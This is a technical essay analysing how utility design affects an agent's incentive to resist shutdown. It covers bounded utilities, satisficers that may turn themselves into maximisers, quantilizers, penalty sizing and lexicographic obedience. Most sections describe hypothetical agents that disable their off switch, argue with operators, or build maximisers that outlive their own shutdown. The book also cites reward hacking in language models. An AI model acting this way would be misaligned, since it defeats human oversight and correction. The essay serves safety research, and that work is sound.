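A neutral agent can get less done because it ignores how likely each length is. Suppose the delivery robot has a 1% chance of a short day. One plan delivers six parcels by noon and ten by evening, and another delivers four by noon and eleven by evening. The first plan delivers 9.96 parcels on average and the second 10.93. If the robot gives short and long days equal weight, it adds each plan's noon and evening totals, gets 16 and 15, and chooses the first plan, which delivers almost one parcel a day fewer on average.

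Thornley replies to this kind of worry that neutral agents can still be useful, because they pursue their goals competently within each length. The trained agents in the grids give him some support, since they collected nearly as many coins as they could for the lengths they chose. A designer could also reduce the robot's loss by fixing the weights in advance at 1% and 99%. The robot would then choose the better plan, and it would still gain nothing by making a short day less likely, because its actions wouldn't change the weights. It would lose out again when the real chance of a shutdown differed from the weights, for example if the operator had already announced that the robot would be switched off at noon.

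## Bounded utilities, satisficing and quantilizers

Compensation, uncertainty and neutrality change how an agent regards shutdown, but the agent still looks for the best plan. A designer could instead limit how hard the agent optimises. The agent might then leave its off switch alone because disabling it wasn't worth the effort, either because a better plan would gain it little or because it stopped looking once a plan was good enough.

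### Bounded utility

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two finite numbers. Suppose the delivery robot's utilities lie between 0 and 1. An action that changes only the probability of one event can then change expected utility by at most the change in probability, because the best and worst outcomes differ by at most 1. The robot won't give up more than a billionth of the scale to make a shutdown one in a billion less likely, so, unlike a robot with a penalty of −∞, it won't ruin its task for a negligible reduction in risk.

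Bounding the utility function doesn't remove the ordinary incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if it delivers all its parcels today and 0 otherwise. Its chance of success is 0.92 if it leaves its switch alone, because the operator may switch it off before it finishes, and 0.999 if it disables the switch. A maximiser disables the switch to gain 0.079 in expected utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that early shutdown sets back any goal that requires the agent to keep running.

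Bounding a utility function doesn't rule out extreme penalties. Take the robot that gets 10 for a normal round and −1,000 for being shut down. If the designer adds 1,000 to each utility and divides by 1,010, shutdown is worth 0, a day with no parcels about 0.990 and a day with ten parcels 1. Every utility now lies between 0 and 1, but the robot behaves as before, because adding a constant to a utility function or dividing it by a positive number doesn't change any choices. Delivering parcels takes up only the top 1% of the scale, and the designer still has to decide how much the task should get.

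How utility approaches its upper bound also affects whether the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) distinguished a utility that levels off gradually from one with a cut-off. If the robot's utility for $n$ parcels is $n/(n+1)$, ten parcels are worth 0.909, a hundred 0.990 and a thousand 0.999. The robot can always gain something by running longer, so it has some reason to avoid shutdown. If its utility instead reaches 1 at ten parcels and stays there, it gains nothing from an eleventh.

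Armstrong noted that an agent with a cut-off may still obsessively count what it has made, like the paperclip-making AI that Goldstein and Robinson described. A robot that is 99.9% sure it has delivered ten parcels can still gain by staying on to check, but only up to a thousandth of its utility scale. It will therefore not resist shutdown if resisting would lower its utility by more than that.

### Accepting what is good enough

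A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot can either leave the switch alone, for an expected utility of 0.92, or disable it, for 0.999. It no longer has to disable the switch, but it is still allowed to.

If a flat battery or heavy traffic lowers the chance of success with the switch left alone to 0.85, only disabling the switch reaches the threshold, and the robot must do it. Raising the threshold has the same effect:

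| Threshold | Leaving the switch alone gives 0.92 | Leaving the switch alone gives 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Either is acceptable | Either is acceptable |
| 0.9 | Either is acceptable | Must disable the switch |
| 0.95 | Must disable the switch | Must disable the switch |

The designer has to set the threshold low enough that an honest plan can reach it even in bad conditions, and accept that the robot may then do mediocre work when it could do better.

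The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify how the robot chooses when both options are acceptable. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If it picks at random from 1,000 acceptable plans and 30 of them involve disabling the switch, it disables the switch 3% of the time. It is also unclear what a satisficer should do when no plan reaches the threshold. One commenter under Armstrong's post suggested that it could make the same decisions as a maximiser until a plan reached the threshold.

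An extreme penalty on shutdown removes most of the benefit of satisficing. Suppose the robot gets 10 for its round and −1,000 for being shut down, and its threshold is 7. If the chance of a press is $p$ and the robot can lower it without losing any task value, it needs

$$10(1-p) - 1{,}000p \ge 7,$$

so $p$ can be at most about 0.3%. The operator presses the button on half of all days, so a normal round is worth −495. A maximiser would interfere with the button because that was the best option, and this satisficer has to interfere because its normal round is so far below the threshold.

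Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a more general reason to doubt that giving up maximisation is enough. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die immediately by running into a ghost, or escape and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

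A satisficer with a threshold of 5 that picks at random from the acceptable outcomes certainly survives in the two cases where death is worth 0, and has an even chance in the other four. It is less biased towards survival than the maximiser in some cases, but it never favours death. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a similar tendency holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes, provided that survival leaves more outcomes open than death does. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes can then redirect the agent from death to survival, and they call this retargeting. The theorem does not cover a rule that always takes the same action, whatever the utilities. But such an agent is hardly useful, and Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods produce agents that are easier to retarget.

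Their result counts possible goals, so it doesn't establish what an agent with one particular goal will do. A designer may pick one of the goals that make shutdown acceptable. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, about the earlier version of these theorems for maximisers, that avoiding shutdown leads an agent to disempower humanity only if the agent thinks this is necessary to avoid shutdown. A satisficer has less reason than a maximiser to go that far, since modest resistance may be enough to reach its threshold.

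### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong's post is about satisficers that can rewrite themselves. His example is an agent that wants paperclips and has a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. He argued that such an agent can reach its threshold very easily by turning itself into a maximiser.

His reasoning begins with the observation that a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. Leaving aside cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser,

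$$E[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \ge E[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}].$$

If a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser that carries out the plan. This is easier when the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple. Armstrong concluded that unless designers find a very good way to forbid such rewriting, they should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

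The word "want" in the title is stronger than the inequality supports. If the agent can already reach the threshold by staying a satisficer, it may rewrite itself but has no need to. When a commenter raised this point, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser is in itself an act that meets the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not.

Another commenter, BruceyB, found a case where the agent does need to rewrite itself. Sally the Satisficer, with a threshold of 9, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 paperclips, and if she refuses them, he offers her 10. Sally knows that if she wins, she will accept the 9, because that meets her threshold. Her expected utility before the toss is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, for an expected utility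 of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so Sally has to become a maximiser before the toss to reach her threshold.

The example depends on Sally deciding one step at a time. If she could commit to a complete strategy in advance, she could choose to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Another commenter replied that this is similar to turning herself into a maximiser in this game. But in a game where several strategies reached the threshold, she would still choose between them by her original rule, so she would not be a maximiser in general.

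Other commenters thought Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. His agent compares its *expected* number of paperclips with 9, so it would accept a plan that has a $10^{-100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips and otherwise makes none. An agent that counts at most 9 paperclips in any outcome would reject that gamble. Armstrong replied that this second agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and the 0.92 and 0.999 example shows that such an agent still disables its switch.

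A satisficer that can't edit its own program could build a maximiser to work for it. The maximiser may keep working after the satisficer has reached its threshold. It may also keep working after someone has shut the satisficer down, because the satisficer can meet its threshold whether or not the maximiser has an off switch.

Armstrong considered requiring the satisficer to also keep its expected utility above the threshold in future. He concluded that it would then blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because an agent that receives no more information never has to lower its estimate.

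His argument shows that the threshold gives no protection by itself, so any protection has to come from how the agent chooses among acceptable options. It doesn't show that every satisficer will become a maximiser.

### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes that choice explicit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the definition and her main theorems. A quantilizer needs a utility function $U$, a fraction $q$ and a reference distribution $D$, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a human driver, would take each action. It then works as follows:

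1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting with the best action, go down the ranking until the actions' reference probabilities add up to $q$. If the last action takes the total past $q$, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, with chances in proportion to the probabilities counted.

With $q = 1$, the quantilizer imitates the reference source. As $q$ approaches 0, it behaves more like a maximiser restricted to actions the source might take.

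Suppose that human drivers disable the delivery robot's switch in one round in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would choose between four plans like this:

| Plan | Reference probability | Chance of delivering everything | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the switch first | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.0001 |
| An excellent route | 0.004 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| A good route | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.5999 |
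| The usual route | 0.975999 | 0.92 | 0 |

The robot delivers everything about 94.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the drivers and 99.9% for a maximiser. It disables the switch once in ten thousand rounds, while the maximiser disables it in every round.

One in ten thousand is the most it could be. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. Dividing by $q$ turns the counted probabilities into chances that add up to 1. An action counted in full therefore has $Q(a) = D(a)/q$, an action counted in part has less than that, and the rest have 0. So for every action

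$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, whether or not the designer knows about it. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all the actions gives

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c].$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the reference source. If disabling the switch has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of disabling the switch. With $q = 0.01$ and a probability of 0.000001 under the reference source, the quantilizer's probability of disabling the switch is at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001.

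Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing from the reference actions gives a better guarantee when the designer knows only the reference source's average cost. An agent that takes some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the source does could exceed the quantilizer's cost bound, because all the hidden cost might lie in that action. *When to use quantilization* applies this to agents that receive a bonus for acting like a human and maximise the total. These agents usually settle on a single action. If people take that action once in 10,000 times, the agent's expected hidden cost from it is 10,000 times theirs.

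### A quantilizer with an extreme penalty

The proof doesn't use the utility function, so a designer could give the robot a shutdown value of −1,000 or −∞ and it would still disable its switch in at most one round in ten thousand. The disabling plan might rank first because of the penalty, but that can't raise the plan's probability above the bound.

The guarantee is much weaker for kinds of resistance that people use often. Suppose human drivers argue with the operator in 2% of rounds. With a shutdown value of −1,000, arguing scores about −92 and the normal round −495, as in the earlier example. Arguing ranks just below disabling the switch and fills almost all of the top 1%, so the robot argues in 99.99% of its rounds. The bound allows this because it equals 0.02/0.01, or 2, and a probability can't be more than 1.

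*New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, where Taylor worked, uses the reference distribution to answer the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Maximising is often a good way to satisfice, but not to quantilize. If actions that hand decisions to a maximiser are very rare in the reference distribution, the quantilizer will very rarely take them, even if they would raise its expected utility.

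This answer works only if delegation is rare. Human drivers routinely use route-planning software, which is a limited kind of maximiser. The reference distribution would have to distinguish between starting a route planner and starting an agent that will defend itself. Designers face the same difficulty when they try to penalise building other agents.

### Many decisions in a row

A one in 10,000 risk that a robot disables its switch may be acceptable for one decision, but over 10,000 such decisions the robot has a 63% chance of disabling it at some point. The human drivers would have a chance of about 1% over the same number of decisions.

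The risk grows faster when the harm takes several steps and the quantilizer chooses each one separately. Suppose disabling the switch means opening a panel, cutting an alarm wire and removing a fuse, and people take each step 1% of the time when they have the opportunity. Only one person in a million would complete all three. But if the robot ranks each step above the alternatives, that step fills the top 1% exactly, and the quantilizer is certain to take it. The factor of $1/q = 100$ applies at each of the three steps, so the robot is a million times more likely than a person to disable the switch.

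The designer could avoid this by having the robot choose a plan for the whole day at once. The three steps then belong to a single plan with a reference probability of one in a million, and the bound for the day is again one in ten thousand. But the robot will gain less from quantilizing, because it can choose only from the best 1% of whole days rather than the best 1% of options at each step. Planning the robot's entire working life at once could remove the guarantee completely. If people would disable the switch at some point in 1% of working lives, the bound with $q = 0.01$ is 100%.

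MIRI's announcement acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly both in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### When the reference behaviour is unsafe

The bound is proportional to how often the reference source disables the switch. If the source does so in one round in a thousand, perhaps for maintenance, the bound rises to 10%. If the source does so in one round in a hundred or more, the robot may disable the switch every time.

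It also matters which human behaviour the designer uses. People operating a delivery vehicle rarely have a reason to tamper with its off switch, because they aren't the ones being switched off. Most people would resist if someone were about to switch them off, so a reference distribution built from that behaviour gives resistance a high probability from the start.

Estimating very small reference probabilities takes a lot of data. If $n$ independent demonstrations contain no case of disabling the switch, a standard statistical rule puts the true chance below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Carey's largest set of demonstrations contained 3,835 attempts at a simulated task. If nobody had disabled a switch in any of them, the rule would put the reference chance below about 0.08%, and the bound for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would be almost 8%. To show that the reference chance is below one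 in a million, the designer would need about three million demonstrations with no such case.

The proof also assumes that the hidden cost is never negative. Carey shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Suppose half of the drivers' routes bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 to the neighbourhood and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average effect is zero. If the harmful routes are slightly faster, a quantilizer with $q$ below one half takes only harmful routes. When hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate the reference source exactly. When hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. Negative hidden costs don't affect the bound on disabling the switch, because that cost is always 0 or 1, but they do affect the wider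 hope that quantilizing keeps an agent's overall behaviour safe.

*When to use quantilization* argues, for the same reason, that only imitation is theoretically safe for a fully general, autonomous agent, because its actions can have enormous good or bad effects later on. Quantilizing may suit narrower tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough and the utility function and demonstrations together contain everything important.

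Carey also tested quantilizers on three games in which the visible reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forwards, when the aim was to move forwards without falling over. In all three games, agents trained to maximise the visible reward got high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them. Quantilizing was clearly better than plain imitation only for the one-legged robot, at $q = 0.01$, and was somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

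These quantilizers were neural networks trained to approximate the definition from a limited set of demonstrations, so the theorems didn't strictly apply to them. The results support the idea that staying close to human behaviour prevents some exploitation of a bad reward. But the games had no off switch, so they didn't test whether a quantilizer would leave one alone.

### Aiming for a range

A satisficer sets a minimum but no maximum, so becoming a maximiser always satisfies it. A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed an agent whose utility is 1 if its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would avoid becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many paperclips. Armstrong objected that the agent was still a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

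His objection is clearest if the range applies to the number of paperclips the agent actually makes. The agent then maximises the probability that this number falls within the range, so it will disable its switch to raise that probability from 0.92 to 0.999.

The result is different if the agent only needs its *expected* total to be in the range and doesn't maximise anything. Suppose the delivery robot aims for an expected total between 4 and 6 parcels, and has a 50% chance of being shut down before it delivers anything. If it plans to deliver ten parcels whenever nobody shuts it down, its expected total is 5. It has met its goal without touching the switch, and it would gain nothing by making shutdown less likely. But with a range of 8 to 9, it could reach its goal only by cutting the chance of shutdown to 20% or less.

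*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops this kind of agent for several measures, such as parcels delivered and energy used. The designer specifies a set of acceptable combinations, and the agent chooses a policy whose expected totals fall within that set, without ever combining the measures into a single number. When several policies qualify, it chooses between them using separate criteria for performance and safety. The project's introduction, *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, contrasts this approach with quantilizing, which still relies on a utility function to rank actions.

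The upper limit allows the robot to disable its switch and then work slowly enough to stay inside the range. To prevent that, the designer has to include the condition of the switch in the safety criteria or make it one of the measures. The design does let the robot apply those criteria without weighing them against the value of more parcels, as long as the range is wide enough to leave it a choice.

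### Limited optimisation in language models

Best-of-N sampling is a practical version of quantilizing for language models. The model writes $N$ responses, another program scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A response can be returned only if the model writes it at least once, so its chance of being returned is at most $N$ times its chance of appearing in a single attempt. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

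*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off between a higher score and staying close to the original model. The paper also proves that results fall further short of the ideal when the scoring program is less accurate, or when training puts a weaker penalty on moving away from the original model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N remains open to reward hacking because the scoring program may be accurate only for typical responses, so an unusual response may score highly because the program overrates it. The paper tests a remedy that lowers the scores of atypical responses.

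*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to the same situation. A small model, Zephyr-7B-β, generated 20 responses to each prompt drawn from a safety dataset, and a reward model scored how harmless they were. The paper proposes that a response scoring above a threshold, −12 in its example, is often acceptable to people, so the system needn't look for the most harmless one. The −12 threshold is meaningful only on that reward model's scale, and the paper suggests using the judgements of GPT-4, a stronger model, to choose a threshold. A harmful response will still pass if the reward model wrongly scores it above the threshold.

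These methods limit optimisation from outside, by controlling which response the system returns. Telling a model to limit itself may be less reliable. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple tasks that lasted many steps. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities close to a target, as a body does with its temperature. In others, it had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance several goals, each with diminishing returns.

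The models often acted sensibly for many steps and clearly understood the task. They then drifted into ignoring the targets, or into maximising one quantity while neglecting the rest, particularly when they had several objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models weren't merely confused, because the failures systematically resembled those of an agent that maximises without limit. The tasks didn't involve shutdown, but the results suggest that a model told to aim for a range might still behave like a maximiser after enough steps, and that a short test would miss this.

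### How strict the limit should be

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes provably causes a catastrophe, although simple or even random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

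*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation of an imperfect objective will start to do harm. This is a serious problem for setting a satisficer's threshold, because the designer would have to know which plans lie above it.

A quantilizer lets the designer start from a tolerable risk instead. If the reference source disables the switch with probability $p$ and the designer accepts a risk of at most $r$ per decision, $q$ must be at least $p/r$. If the reference chance is one in a million and the designer accepts one in 100,000, the robot can choose from the top 10% of actions. If the designer accepts only one in a million, $q$ must be 1, and the robot can do no better than the people it imitates.

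## Finite penalties, safety budgets and ranked priorities

A quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on the penalties in its utility function. A maximiser has no such guarantee, so a designer who relies on a penalty needs to know how large to make it. The penalty might be for an unsafe act by the robot itself, such as disabling its off switch.

### How large a penalty has to be

The delivery robot can take a quiet route, which is worth 10 and never harms the switch. It can also cut through a building site, which is worth 12 unless the robot hits some scaffolding and breaks its switch. That happens with probability $p$, and the robot then gets $-K$ instead of 12. It prefers the quiet route if

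$$12(1-p) - pK < 10, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad K > \frac{2}{p} - 12.$$

| Chance of breaking the switch | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 188 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19,988 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,999,988 |

No finite penalty is large enough to deter every risk, and the designer rarely knows in advance how small the relevant risks will be. This makes −∞ tempting because it seems to cover every case.

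The designer needs huge penalties only for accidents and gambles. If the robot breaks the switch on purpose, $p$ is 1 and the formula gives −10, so the designer can deter the robot just by giving it nothing for that round.

A penalty of two million also has the usual drawback of extreme penalties, because the robot would give up a whole round to lower the chance of breaking the switch by just over five in a million.

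### Calculating a sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a sufficient penalty from the properties of the environment. In their setting, every task eventually ends in a safe or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible from every starting point. Their "Minmax penalty" is

$$\bar R_{MIN} = \min\left\{R_{MIN},\; (R_{MIN} - R_{MAX})\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

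$R_{MIN}$ and $R_{MAX}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards for one step. $D$, the diameter, is the longest average time that any policy takes to reach an ending. $C$, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state in which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

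An unsafe policy can gain at most $R_{MAX} - R_{MIN}$ per step for about $D$ steps, and it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least $C$. If the penalty times $C$ is more than the largest possible total gain, the unsafe policy isn't worthwhile.

For the two routes at a risk of 1%, the ordinary rewards range from 10 to 12, $D$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.01, so the formula gives −200. That penalty is sufficient, but larger than the 188 needed. *ROSARL* also claims that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards. This is too strong, since −190 is enough to keep the robot on the quiet route. In the paper's four-state example, a milder penalty calculated without $D$ also produced safe policies.

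If two routes are equally safe, $C$ is zero by definition, and the formula gives no finite penalty. The designer could use the smallest nonzero difference in risk instead, but that may be tiny. The robot that could barricade itself in the depot would lower its risk by one in a billion if it did so, but would give up ten parcels. The formula then gives a penalty of −10 billion, and any harsher penalty makes the robot barricade itself. Nangue Tasse and colleagues wanted a penalty that minimises risk whatever the task rewards are. Such a penalty, though finite, gives safety lexicographic priority in that environment.

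In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) avoided small probabilities by assuming that each action has only one possible outcome. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian. Once the car is going too fast to stop in time, nothing it does can prevent the collision, even though it hasn't hit anyone yet. They assume that a violation follows within $H^*$ steps of any such point. After a violation, the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever (here $C$ is the penalty, not the controllability).

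An agent that takes an unsafe action can collect at most $r_{max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin. An agent that stays safe collects at least $r_{min}$ at every step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, staying safe is better whenever

$$C > \frac{r_{max} - r_{min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{max}.$$

If rewards run from 0 to 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a violation that follows within ten steps needs a penalty of about 1.06 per step. A delay of 500 steps raises this to about 1,500, and a delay of 1,000 steps to about 232,000, because discounting shrinks distant penalties. This method suits collisions better than a gradual loss of control, such as a robot slowly teaching its operator to ignore warnings.

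### What an oversized penalty does to learning

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and −5 in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. A random move replaced the agent's chosen move a quarter of the time. The agent learned unsafe policies when the penalty was small and took longer to settle on a policy when it was large.

Large penalties can slow learning, partly because the robot may need many more trips to estimate a route's value accurately. Suppose it estimates the value of the building-site route by averaging its results. With a 1% risk and a penalty of 188, it needs about 400 trips to bring the typical error in the average down to 1. With a risk of one in a million and a penalty of two million, it needs about four million trips. After 1,000 of these trips, there is a 99.9% chance that the robot has never broken its switch, in which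 case its estimate is 12. If it has broken the switch once, its estimate is about −1,988. Neither is within 1 of the true value, which is about 10.

*ROSARL* deals with this by having the agent estimate the penalty while it learns, from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has predicted. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the run, this agent collided far less often than one trained with a standard algorithm or with either of two constrained algorithms, but it earned less reward. The paper acknowledges that its agents became very risk-averse. The method also treats every unsafe ending as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts the same as injuring a child.

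Thomas and colleagues' proof uses an agent that assumes the worst outcome its models of the world allow. In practice, averaging over the models worked better, probably because the worst-case assumption discouraged exploration. Their agents learned several simulated movement tasks with far fewer safety violations than agents trained with the other safety methods they tested, and performed comparably. A calculated penalty can therefore work when the violation is easy to define and happens soon after the mistake, but neither group tested agents that could tamper with an off switch.

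### A budget for harm

The designer can also state how much risk is acceptable and leave the algorithm to find the penalty. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards on the way. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit $d$ on its expected total:

$$\text{maximise } E[\text{reward}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E[\text{cost}] \le d.$$

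If breaking the switch has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost in a single round is the probability of breaking the switch. The limit $d$ is then a safety budget.

If the budget is one in a thousand, the robot can take the building-site route, which has a 1% risk, only one time in ten. The average task value is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11.88 = 10.188. No fixed penalty makes the robot strictly prefer this mixture. It always takes the building-site route if the penalty is below 188 and never takes it if the penalty is above 188.

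The usual way to solve such a problem is to charge the agent a price $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the budget. If the robot takes the building-site route with probability $q$, it maximises

$$10 + 1.88q - \lambda(0.01q - 0.001).$$

Increasing $q$ helps if $\lambda$ is below 188 and hurts if it is above. The multiplier that solves the problem is therefore 188, which is also the smallest sufficient penalty. The multiplier is the same for any budget between 0 and 1%. It gives the value of relaxing the budget, so raising the budget by 0.1 percentage points would gain the robot 0.188.

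An algorithm can find this number by raising the multiplier when the agent exceeds its budget and lowering it when the agent stays below. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and changes each round by 1,000 times the difference between the risk and the budget. The robot takes the building-site route at first, so the multiplier rises by 9 each round and passes 188 after 21 rounds. The robot then switches to the quiet route, and the multiplier falls by 1 each round until the robot prefers the building-site route again. In the long run, the robot takes the building-site route one time in ten, so its average risk equals its budget.

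A budget also prevents tiny differences in risk from determining the robot's decisions. If its budget is one in 100,000 and its normal round has a risk of one in a million, it gains nothing by barricading itself in the depot to lower that risk by another one in a billion. It can also ignore an extortionist's threat if the resulting risk is still within the budget.

All this fails if no policy meets the budget. Suppose even the quiet route breaks the switch once in 10,000 rounds, while the budget is one in 100,000. The robot exceeds its budget whatever it does, so the multiplier rises by at least 0.09 every round. After a million rounds it is at least 90,000, and it keeps growing. Eventually the robot will ruin its task for any reduction in risk, however small, just as it would with a penalty of −∞. The same happens if the designer sets the budget at zero and no policy is perfectly safe.

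The budget also has to cover the right period, because risk adds up over many rounds, as it does for a quantilizer. The budget limits only the average risk, so the robot can take all the allowed risk in a few dangerous rounds. For example, its risk is ten times the budget on days when it crosses the building site.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that specifying the cost can be as hard as specifying the reward, and that designers typically set the budget so high that violations remain frequent. In their main experiment, they gave the two constrained algorithms a budget of zero, which worked best of the values they tried, but those agents still took short, risky paths and often collided. This result is evidence about how well the two algorithms enforce a budget, not evidence against having one.

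### The argument for an infinite gap

A safety budget still lets the robot accept some risk in exchange for more parcels. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that no amount of task value should compensate for disobeying a shutdown instruction.

In this model, each option says whether the robot shuts down and what it does about its task. A human has told the robot either to shut down or to stay on, and the robot should never block or cause a shutdown against that instruction. Preferences about the task are also assumed not to depend on whether the robot shuts down, and vice versa, so the utility of an option is the value of the task plus a separate value for being on or off.

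No fixed value for being off satisfies both requirements, so the value has to depend on the instruction. The robot gets a bonus for being off if the human said "shut down", and the same bonus for being on if the human said "stay on". The bonus has to exceed the most the robot could gain on the task by disobeying. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus just above 10 is enough. If disobeying lets the robot gain 10 on each of three tasks, the bonus must exceed 30, and for a thousand tasks it must exceed 10,000.

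Benavoli and colleagues set no limit on the number of tasks, so no finite bonus for obedience is always enough. An infinite bonus would give every obedient option the same infinite utility, regardless of its task value. They therefore use a lexicographic utility, which compares options by obedience first and uses task value only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of small gains in task value can make up for a loss of obedience.

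The argument holds only if the total task value has no limit. If the designer caps it at 100, a bonus of 101 is enough for any number of tasks, so an infinite gap is unnecessary.

Benavoli and colleagues also show why a robot may fail to learn the ranking from examples of human preferences. If the data don't record which instruction the human had given, the robot learns whichever preference was more common. It will resist shutdown if people in the examples mostly wanted it on, and seek shutdown if they mostly wanted it off. They suggest building the obedience level into the robot and having it learn only the task values.

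Tiny probabilities don't cause trouble in their model because each option settles for certain whether the robot shuts down, so two obedient options tie exactly. They acknowledge that other rules are harder to rank this way. A robot that gives "do not kill" lexicographic priority might refuse to drive at all, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They consider shutdown more tractable because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over when an autopilot switches off.

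This works if the ranking scores the robot's *decision* to obey. If it scores whether the system actually stops, tiny differences in probability can again determine what the robot does. Suppose a normal shutdown has a one in a million chance of failing because a relay sticks, and driving into the river first lowers that chance by one in a billion. A robot that ranks a successful shutdown above everything else will drive into the river.

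The model also takes the instruction as given, so it doesn't cover what the robot does before receiving it. A robot that will obey either instruction gets the full score for obedience whichever one it receives, so task value determines whether it tries to influence the human. If the robot gets no task value after a shutdown, its shutdown value is 0, well below the earlier threshold of 7.75. The robot therefore argues with its operator, even though obedience has absolute priority over its task.

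### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi ranks several kinds of good behaviour above the task, which could rule out some of this manipulation. He uses a version of the off-switch game in which neither the human nor the AI assistant sees everything, and acting without approval disables the switch. The assistant can also send the human a message. It has five objectives, in this order:

1. Deference ($U_1$) scores 1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
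2. Switch access ($U_2$) loses points for any change in the predicted chance that the off switch will work.
3. Truthfulness ($U_3$) scores 1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution ($U_4$) loses points for changing a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact. Its lowest possible score is −1.
5. Task usefulness ($U_5$) lies between $-B$ and $B$.

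The assistant maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$. The weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and must satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $c_{min}$ is the smallest loss of caution that the assistant can incur, apart from none at all.

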